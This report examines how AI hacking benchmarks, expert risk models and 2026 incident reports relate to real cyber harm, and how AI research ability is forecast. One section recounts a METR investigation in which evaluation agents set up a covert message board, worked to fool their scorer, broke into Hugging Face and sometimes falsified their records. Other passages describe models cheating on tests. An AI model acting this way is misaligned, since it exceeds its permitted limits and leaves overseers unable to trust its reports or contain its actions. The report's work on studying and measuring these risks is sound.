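Other things would probably change too. A model that improves malware can probably also write phishing emails and help the gang find its way around a network. If it raised all three chances of success by a factor of 1.4, expected damage would rise by a factor of 1.4³ ≈ 2.7. If it also let each gang make twice as many attempts, damage would rise by a factor of about 5.5. New gangs might also join in, because attacks would be more profitable. But defenders can use the same models, and companies that suffer more attacks tend to spend more on security.

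Improving the malware step alone can at most quadruple the damage, because its chance of success can't go above 100%. The pilot left out the number of attackers and the number of attempts, which have no such limit.

### Two readings of the same exercises

The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart. The range of 40–65% hides how far apart the groups ended up. Plain averages of their published final answers are as follows:

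| Hardest exercise the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. It also thought the hardest exercises were close to real malware work. Frog WAF, for example, requires getting past a web firewall, and one expert had seen fairly good attackers work hard to avoid such firewalls.

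Group B replied, in effect, that a model could solve every puzzle and still add little to a real operation, because each puzzle is an isolated problem and a real operation involves many messy, connected ones. The group also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well.

Both groups had accepted the same hypothetical test result but disagreed about what it meant outside the test. The results of Murray and colleagues show the size of this inference gap. On the hardest exercise, Group A's average implies 2.9 times the baseline damage and Group B's implies 1.5 times. Running more models on Cybench could not settle which group is right. The researchers conclude that building more exercises of this kind won't help either, and recommend uplift trials that measure the real task more directly.

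The workshop may have widened the split. One member of Group A raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after seeing that the other two had said 55% and 60%. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard an exercise was and more about whether it resembled a real network. But the groups already differed on Network Tools before they discussed it, with first answers of 35–55% in Group A and 25–30% in Group B. The pilot had three people in Group A and two in Group B, too few to show which view is more common among specialists.

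First solve time was also an imperfect measure. Unbreakable had taken people about three times as long as Network Tools, yet Group A gave it a slightly lower estimate. One member thought Unbreakable was more tedious than creative. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each exercise simply because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

### Nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, SaferAI published the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to state hackers who cut off power to a million customers or steal missile designs. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They also estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage,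 all of which the pilot had left out.

A second test, *BountyBench* (2025), asks AI agents to detect, exploit or repair 40 software flaws from bug bounty programmes, where companies pay people to report flaws. This partly answers Group B, since the flaws come from real software. Each flaw also has a dollar value, but a bounty is the price of a report, not the damage a criminal could have done, so it can't replace a risk model. SaferAI used the detection tasks, which were the hardest, and the best agent it knew of had solved 12.5% of them.

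The best-documented scenario is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. A gang of about ten people gets in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and hopes for a ransom of about $100,000. These are the main estimates without AI:

| Factor | Most likely value |
|---|---|
| Gangs that carry out this attack | 10 (range 1–40) |
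| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (range 75–500) |
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving through the network | 65% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

Multiplying the six percentages gives about 3.3%. At 2,000 attempts a year, that makes roughly 66 ransoms totaling $6.6 million, not counting the victims' recovery costs. This is only a rough check on the baseline.

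The estimate of ten gangs depends heavily on judgement. The researchers started from about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these had the right size and skill, that 40% of those 200 went after companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the rest got in through software flaws. Their sources' figures for the share that steal and encrypt ranged from about 30% to over 90%, partly because the sources counted different things. Using 80% instead of 40% for this share would have doubled the number of gangs and the expected damage.

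Multiplying the most likely values also tends to give too low an average when a range is lopsided. There may be 30 more gangs than the most likely value but only nine fewer. SaferAI uses this formula for the mean of such a quantity:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If 1 and 40 were the limits, the mean would be (1 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.5 gangs instead of 10. The researchers used Monte Carlo sampling to include the whole range in the calculation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values, then repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year.

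### What the experts and the simulated experts found

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only the ransomware scenario, because ten factors at five levels of AI ability already meant up to 50 estimates each. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds. They also used these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

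The human experts judged that AI increased ransomware risk at both levels SaferAI examined: the best AI of October 2025, and a future model that solves every task in both tests. Their estimated increases were much larger than those from the simulated experts, in places more than ten times as large. A minority of very high values pulled the humans' average above at least three quarters of their sampled results. The range of possible damage was even wider for the future model. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, which seems right given this much uncertainty.

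The large gap in total risk came from the quantities, for which the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower than the humans did. Their probabilities for the individual steps were on average within 6% of the humans'. The quantities are multiplied together, so if the simulated experts gave half the human figure for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack, their total would be an eighth as large, even if both groups agreed on the probability of every step.

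The simulated experts resembled the more cautious humans, so using them partly favors one side of the dispute between Groups A and B. They were also sometimes inconsistent, estimating less added risk from a model that could solve a harder task. Some of the humans made mistakes too. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

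In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time added to the risk. The largest relative increase was for the amateur who diverts invoices, because AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The estimates showed no general pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

Three features of the study weaken the seven-in-nine result as evidence about cybercrime in general. SaferAI picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so most of the results were likely to be positive. Most of the estimates came from simulated experts. Neither test measures social engineering, the skill of deceiving people, which the invoice scenario mainly depends on.

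The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. In the espionage scenario, small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large fall in the total. But part of the fall in both scenarios is a statistical artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. For example, if the range for the number of gangs changed from 1–40 to 5–15 and the most likely value stayed at 10, the mean would fall from 13.5 to 10. The same effect probably lowered some of the simulated experts' other estimates, so the true increases in risk may be larger than the study's estimates.

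### Objections to the numbers

**Small panels** are the easiest weakness to fix, given enough money. The pilot's main result depends on five people and the ransomware estimate on nine, all of whom had to know both AI and cybersecurity. More experts would reduce the error from who happened to attend, but they would not close the inference gap if specialists in general are as divided as Groups A and B.

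**A score on one test has to stand for many different skills.** SaferAI linked each factor, including the chance that a victim pays, to either Cybench or BountyBench. Several experts found it hard to infer from a model's coding ability how well it would negotiate a ransom. They also pointed to obstacles that have little to do with technical skill. For example, LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

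SaferAI also ranks tasks by difficulty and assumes that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones. The best BountyBench agent had solved the tasks that SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, and failed all the others. SaferAI treated this record as the ability to solve tasks 1 to 14, although the agent had solved only two of them.

**The estimates assume that every attacker has full access to the AI.** SaferAI defends this by noting that people can still get around the safeguards of leading models. If later versions include a probability of access, it should apply only to the added damage, because attackers without AI would do the same damage as before. If a model raises damage by a factor of 2.6 but only a quarter of attackers can use it, the overall factor is 1 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.4. Restricting access could therefore change the estimate as much as a large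 difference in test scores.

**Saturation** already limits part of the study. SaferAI chose Cybench partly because models still scored well below the maximum, but within months the best models solved nearly all of it. The curve ends at the maximum score, so it gives the same estimate for every model that solves all the exercises.

The method also reveals little about very rare and very costly attacks, because the experts gave ranges for averages. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) asked directly about one such event, in which a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, causes at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Respondents' median probability of this roughly tripled under the assumption that a particular AI hacking capability became widely available. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens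 of billions of dollars. This survey was small too, and its results aren't comparable with SaferAI's, but they suggest that a few extreme events could account for much of the expected harm.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

A commenter named Fabien made a more basic criticism of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the SaferAI researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong. He suspected that experts would do better if someone simply described a new model to them and asked how much damage it would cause. He argued that an expert estimating the total can account for how attackers and defenders react to each other, which a fixed formula leaves out. For example, attacks multiply when they become profitable, and defenders invest more when losses grow.

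The researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates. They also worried that people who estimate a total may each be imagining a different attack. Fabien replied that if experts agree on every part but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, and averaging their answers to the parts only hides that disagreement.

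Both sides have a point. The worked examples above show how easily a formula turns small differences into large ones, and SaferAI conceded that the main weaknesses of its models are their fixed structure and reliance on two tests. But estimating only the total would not have shown that the simulated and human experts agreed about the steps of an attack and disagreed about how many attacks there would be. The researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the formula, but so far they have lacked the time and money.

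SaferAI mainly defends its estimates by arguing, as defenders of the epidemic estimates do, that explicit numbers let people find out where they disagree. It compares its work to the first large study of nuclear reactor risk, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Critics attacked that study's probabilities, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had correctly found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such faults. The comparison has limits because criminals, unlike reactor parts, change their behaviour in response to better defences.

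Explicit numbers can also turn out to be wrong, which makes it possible to improve them. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures hardly change, the modellers should look for the mistake. One of their ransomware models predicts that each gang will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see. It would still be hard to tell how much of the increase was due to AI, because AI models, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time. The researchers therefore also want to publish predictions before uplift trials, where a comparison group would make the effect of AI easier to isolate.

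## Hacking tests and the cyberattacks of 2026

In autumn 2026, British and American agencies began to report more cyberattacks by people using AI. Over the previous year, models had repeatedly exceeded their testers' forecasts. Cybersecurity now has more real-world evidence than any other field on whether harm rises with test scores.

### Test results through the year

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two kinds of hacking test. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it must plan a whole attack and carry it out over many steps.

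AISI uses the narrow tasks to estimate a **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, describes how the institute's view of the trend changed. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Over a year the difference is large:

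- doubling every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as long
- doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times as long

The next models improved faster than even the faster trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost two years. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model at the time, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed. When AISI removed its usual limit on how much text a model can process per task, the latest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

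The ranges held out a little longer:

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview is the first model to finish |
| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finishes 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finishes 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | The newer Mythos Preview finishes 3 of 10, the first model to do so |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra solves it in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

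The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks two years earlier. The pass rate on expert-level narrow tasks rose from 52.4% for GPT-5.4 to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

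AISI meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. It spent five months building the range, took advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the first time AISI used the range, both models found routes the designers had not planned. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

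Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed every time in about one set of twelve runs in twenty. It is less certain what the result means outside the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A set-up error also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result therefore shows more about moving through a network than about breaking into one. In April, UK AISI had cautioned that its ranges could not show whether a model would succeed against a well-defended system, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges but still has no active defenders.

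Other testers also had trouble keeping up. Cybench was already saturated, and Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that the security firm Armadin's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. A saturated test can also hide a real weakness. In September, the consulting firm Booz Allen found that models from every source scored near the maximum at exploiting a planted flaw, but all nine models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library (The Next Web, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*).

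### The attacks that agencies reported

Most of the reports concern "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which an AI planner splits the operator's goal into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose the next step, often against many targets at once. Many began as tools for authorised security testing. The best known is ARTEX. It became available for anyone to download in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks.

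The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describe the main reports:

| Reported in 2026 | By | What it covers | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | CrowdStrike, a security firm | One campaign with ARTEX by a China-based group | More than 200 organisations targeted, malware planted at nine |
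| October 21 | Microsoft | One campaign with ARTEX by a group aligned with the Chinese state | Attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts |
| November 24 | NCSC | A "marked rise" since September in attacks that AI assisted | None |
| Early December | CISA, the US cyber defence agency | Incidents at federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure | "Numerous" |
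| December 5 | FBI | Campaigns worldwide since at least October | None |

The two company reports are precise, but each covers a single group. The three government reports are much broader but contain no count that could be compared with a later one. CISA does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. This matters because the group CrowdStrike described planted malware at fewer than one in twenty of its targets. The FBI named no victims. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that, according to the NCSC, some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers access they could use later.

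The reports are good evidence that attackers used AI, but much weaker evidence that AI caused attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month, and the number involving AI rises from 50 to 400 by autumn while the total stays the same. Attacks with AI have risen eightfold, but there are no more victims than before. Some increase in total attacks is likely because AI makes them cheaper, but to measure it an agency would have to publish the total as well as the number that involved AI.

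Even the NCSC's statements are hard to reconcile. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on November 3 that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency said attacks using AI had been rising since September. The first statement may have been about the use of newly found flaws and the second about attacks of any kind. Or the agency may not have recognised the rise until late November, in which case observed harm lags behind actual harm as well as behind test scores.

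### Why scores and attacks are hard to line up

Nobody has shown that the attackers behind September's rise in attacks had the models whose scores jumped in April. The NCSC says attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's model without permission.

Open models are behind the best closed ones, and AISI has measured by how much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That suggests a different sequence:

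- **November 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5.
- **June 2026:** GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, gets about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones.
- **July:** ARTEX becomes available.
- **August:** the earliest malicious use of ARTEX that the FBI has traced.
- **September:** the start of the rise that the NCSC reported.

If this sequence is right, the relevant score was ten months old when attacks rose, and the April results had little to do with the rise. This is a conjecture, because no agency has published which models the attackers ran, but it fits the evidence at least as well as the simpler explanation. It also implies that the release of a tool, ARTEX, contributed as much to the rise as progress in the models did. The release didn't make the models themselves better at hacking, so nobody could have predicted it from a capability score.

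GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so if open models again took four to seven months to catch up, one would be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. AISI warns, however, that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Early evidence points to a longer wait. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, which its developer planned to release openly in July, performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

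A model's score on a hacking test also doesn't show how attackers will use its abilities. A spy agency might use a better tool quietly against a few ministries, while a ransomware gang might use the same tool against every small business it can reach. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change attackers' speed and scale more than their goals. In the campaigns documented so far, people still picked the targets.

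Defenders have the tools too. UK AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to check its own cloud systems, and found and fixed several mistakes. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. A higher score can therefore mean fewer attacks in the long run, but the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more at first, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

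Recorded attacks also depend on what defenders notice. The NCSC describes the frameworks as noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Suppose AI and human attackers carry out equal numbers of attacks, and defenders notice 80% of the AI attacks and 40% of the human ones. AI then appears to account for two thirds of all attacks (0.8 / 1.2) when the true share is half. If later frameworks are quieter, as the NCSC thinks possible, the recorded number of AI attacks could fall while the real number rises. Victims may also choose not to disclose a break-in.

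Technical faults can also be mistaken for AI attacks. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the warning came weeks after widespread outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies. Officials attributed most of the outages to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

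The British finding most useful to test designers is that the attacks the NCSC saw exploited known kinds of weakness, using tools that a typical attacker could already get. The AI agents running those tools were quicker than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failure and cost little to run at scale. In several cases that Microsoft described, the attackers went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in its cloud systems in under three hours. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

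Most hacking tests record the hardest thing a model can do, but these attacks depended on doing easy things many times. Prices matter more than top scores for that. AISI calculated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did not get as far. With $1,000, an attacker could pay for about 12 runs of the first model or 840 of the second. Suppose the stronger model breaks into 20% of the organisations it tries and the weaker one into only 2%:

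- stronger model: 12 × 0.20 ≈ 2 break-ins
- weaker model: 840 × 0.02 ≈ 17 break-ins

The success rates are invented, but they show how ranking by score can reverse the ranking by harm. The example is also relevant to SaferAI's risk models. The least certain inputs in those models were the numbers of attackers and attempts, and the autumn's attacks seem to have changed these inputs the most.

CSIS recommends measuring how much a model changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability and concealment, and how much expertise the attacker still needs. For hacking, that could mean testing models on ordinary, badly maintained networks and reporting the cost per break-in, the number of targets per hour and the alerts set off. AISI has started to report costs. It also plans to add active defenders, which would at least make it possible to count alerts.

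Hard tests are still useful because attackers may later be able to do what only the best models can do now. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. On the day of that result, the NCSC warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that their risks had changed. A week earlier, it had said that the attacks it was seeing involved nothing new. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one was about the models attackers were already using and the warning was about what may reach them later.

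### The attack that began inside a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Here the models under test caused the harm, whereas in the earlier cases people had used AI as a tool. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the break-in happened.

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw did not allow the required attack. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, discovered one another and set up an unauthorised message board. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

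The agents worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments that produced information for the others, and the group reached results that METR thinks no single agent could have reached. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. They seem to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal the answers, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small passages in which agents falsified what they had done.

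METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 extremely long records, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. Those agents often made mistakes, so the totals of 1,200 and 700 are estimates. But the main account is based on the messages and reasoning of the agents under investigation, which is unusually direct evidence. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigation did not include a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

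A capability score would have recorded almost none of this. If two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, both score 60%, even if one of them also attacks another company along the way. If the cheating had worked, it would have raised the score and made the model look better at exploiting software than it was. Even a correct forecast of every ExploitGym result would not have predicted the break-in. Weaker agents could not have carried out the attack, but whether it happened also depended on what the agents did when they could not solve a task, and on how well OpenAI had contained them. Scores for single agents also don't measure what a large group can do together.

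An earlier incident would have been a better warning than any test score. Weeks before, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had also been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had used shared systems to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days.

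Rule-breaking is common in hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a British study of the problem tried to get around the rules. UK AISI has also investigated a case in one of its own cyber tests and described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". Evaluators could report this behaviour next to the score, for example as the share of runs in which an agent went beyond its permitted targets. Forecasters could then predict that share too.

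### Forecasting incidents instead of scores

Forecasters can also predict harmful events directly, since some harm may arise in ways that no evaluation score captures. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, tries this for terrorism. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack by cyber, biological or chemical means, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen.

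Predictions of this kind have an advantage over a bare probability of catastrophe because an investigation could later contradict their details. Governments can also act on them beforehand by blocking the attack routes they describe. But they concern how an attack will happen, so nobody can score them until one occurs, and years without one count neither for nor against them. All nine also depend on the same event, so several could fail together if the authors have misjudged who is likely to attack. The nine outcomes would therefore reveal much less about the authors' forecasting skill than the answers to nine unrelated questions would. To score the predictions, people would also have to agree on which attack was the first major one and how much AI must have contributed to it.

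Officials also forecast incidents, usually in less precise terms. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* announced that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast has a deadline, but its other terms are vague. It may already have come true if an attempted break-in at a power company counts, given the FBI's reports of campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world. If it requires a blackout that would not have happened without AI, it could turn out to be wrong in 2028 even after hundreds of attacks.

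| Target | When the answer arrives | How clear it is | How close it is to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model solves Zero Energy | Around the model's release, before most attackers have the ability | Clear, if the question fixes the set-up and safeguards | Distant |
| A rise in attacks that involve AI | Weeks or months after the attacks | Poor while agencies publish no counts | Close, but attempts and break-ins are mixed together |
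| A first major AI-enabled terrorist attack | After the damage | Open to dispute over "major" and "AI-enabled" | The harm itself |

Test results do better on the first two measures, although they could become less clear. Constantin reports that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models, and a classified result cannot settle a public forecast.

Some useful forecasting targets lie between a test result and a disaster, such as the number of ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet. A count covering June 1 to November 24 found 8,427, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the code-hosting site GitHub removed the program on October 8. Anyone can repeat the count with the same method, and it doesn't depend on victims coming forward. It would have shown within weeks that removing the original had not stopped the tool from spreading.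 But The Hacker News points out that researchers and security testers also run these panels, so the count measures access to the tool rather than attacks.

The time attackers take to get from first contact to privileged access would be a measure more closely tied to harm, because it determines how long defenders have to react. Security firms already calculate it when they investigate break-ins. If several firms published the median every quarter, separately for attacks with and without AI, forecasters would have a regular number to predict, and test designers could compare their cyber ranges with real attacks.

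## Tests of AI research ability and forecasts of faster AI progress

Skill at AI research harms nobody by itself, unlike skill at hacking or virology, which can lead to damage fairly directly. Google, OpenAI and other developers treat it as a dangerous capability because it could speed up the development of all the others. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, each generation would help build the next one sooner. METR notes that, under some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate would then take months.

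Faster progress leaves less time to respond to a warning. In the earlier example of a safety buffer, tripling the speed of progress would shrink the gap between the precursor and the danger from 7.2 months to 2.4. Safeguards took three months to put in place, so they would come too late however often the company tested.

### What RE-Bench and the time horizon measure

RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. A person or an AI agent gets a working but mediocre solution, a computer with one to six powerful AI chips and a way to check the score. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. People had about a day for each task, and the best human results average roughly 1.4.

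METR's time horizon covers a wider range of difficulty. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores were a poor guide to what a model could do in practice. Like UK AISI's hacking horizons, it measures tasks by how long they take humans, but METR's main figure, the 50% horizon, uses a success rate of 50% rather than AISI's 80%.

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and runs the model six times on each one. It then fits an S-shaped curve, where *t* is the human time and σ is the function from the statistical forecasts earlier:

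P(success) = σ(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*)

The 50% horizon is the time at which the expression in brackets equals zero. With *t* in minutes, *a* = 4.8 and *b* = 0.6, it is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The 80% horizon on the same curve is about 52 minutes, so a forecast has to specify the success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows the code. The model also doesn't have an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always solved around a third, always failed another third and had mixed results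 on the rest.

### Where the tests stand in late 2026

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Forecasters underestimated this too. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of it exceeding about 40 hours, a working week. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had changed its tasks by November, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

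The longer horizons are also much less certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough for it. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

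Equal steps on the scale also may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line through such data assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length, which is true in only part of the range.

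METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by repeated trial and error when a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

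Some evidence suggests that judgment is improving too. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing a next step is a much smaller task than planning a month of research.

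RE-Bench has become less useful as a separate forecasting target. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, higher than the expert reference solution's score. METR also now includes RE-Bench tasks in its time horizon suite, which the leading models had nearly saturated by early 2026.

### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what such results would imply. The main question was whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029.

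The organisers measured progress in effective compute, the quantity from the safety buffer example, which they defined more exactly. The growth in effective compute between an older model and a better, newer one is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer one using the older algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. For example, if the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

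The forecast event happens if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least the factor it grew by in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a much bigger change than a tripling of the yearly growth factor. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year:

- six years at the old pace: 10⁶ = 1,000,000
- growth needed per year to do the same in two years: √1,000,000 = 1,000

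Tripling the pace turns tenfold yearly growth into thousandfold growth, because growth compounds.

The median forecasts were as follows:

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They expected faster gains to come mainly from post-training, the training and tuning that developers do after a model's main training run.

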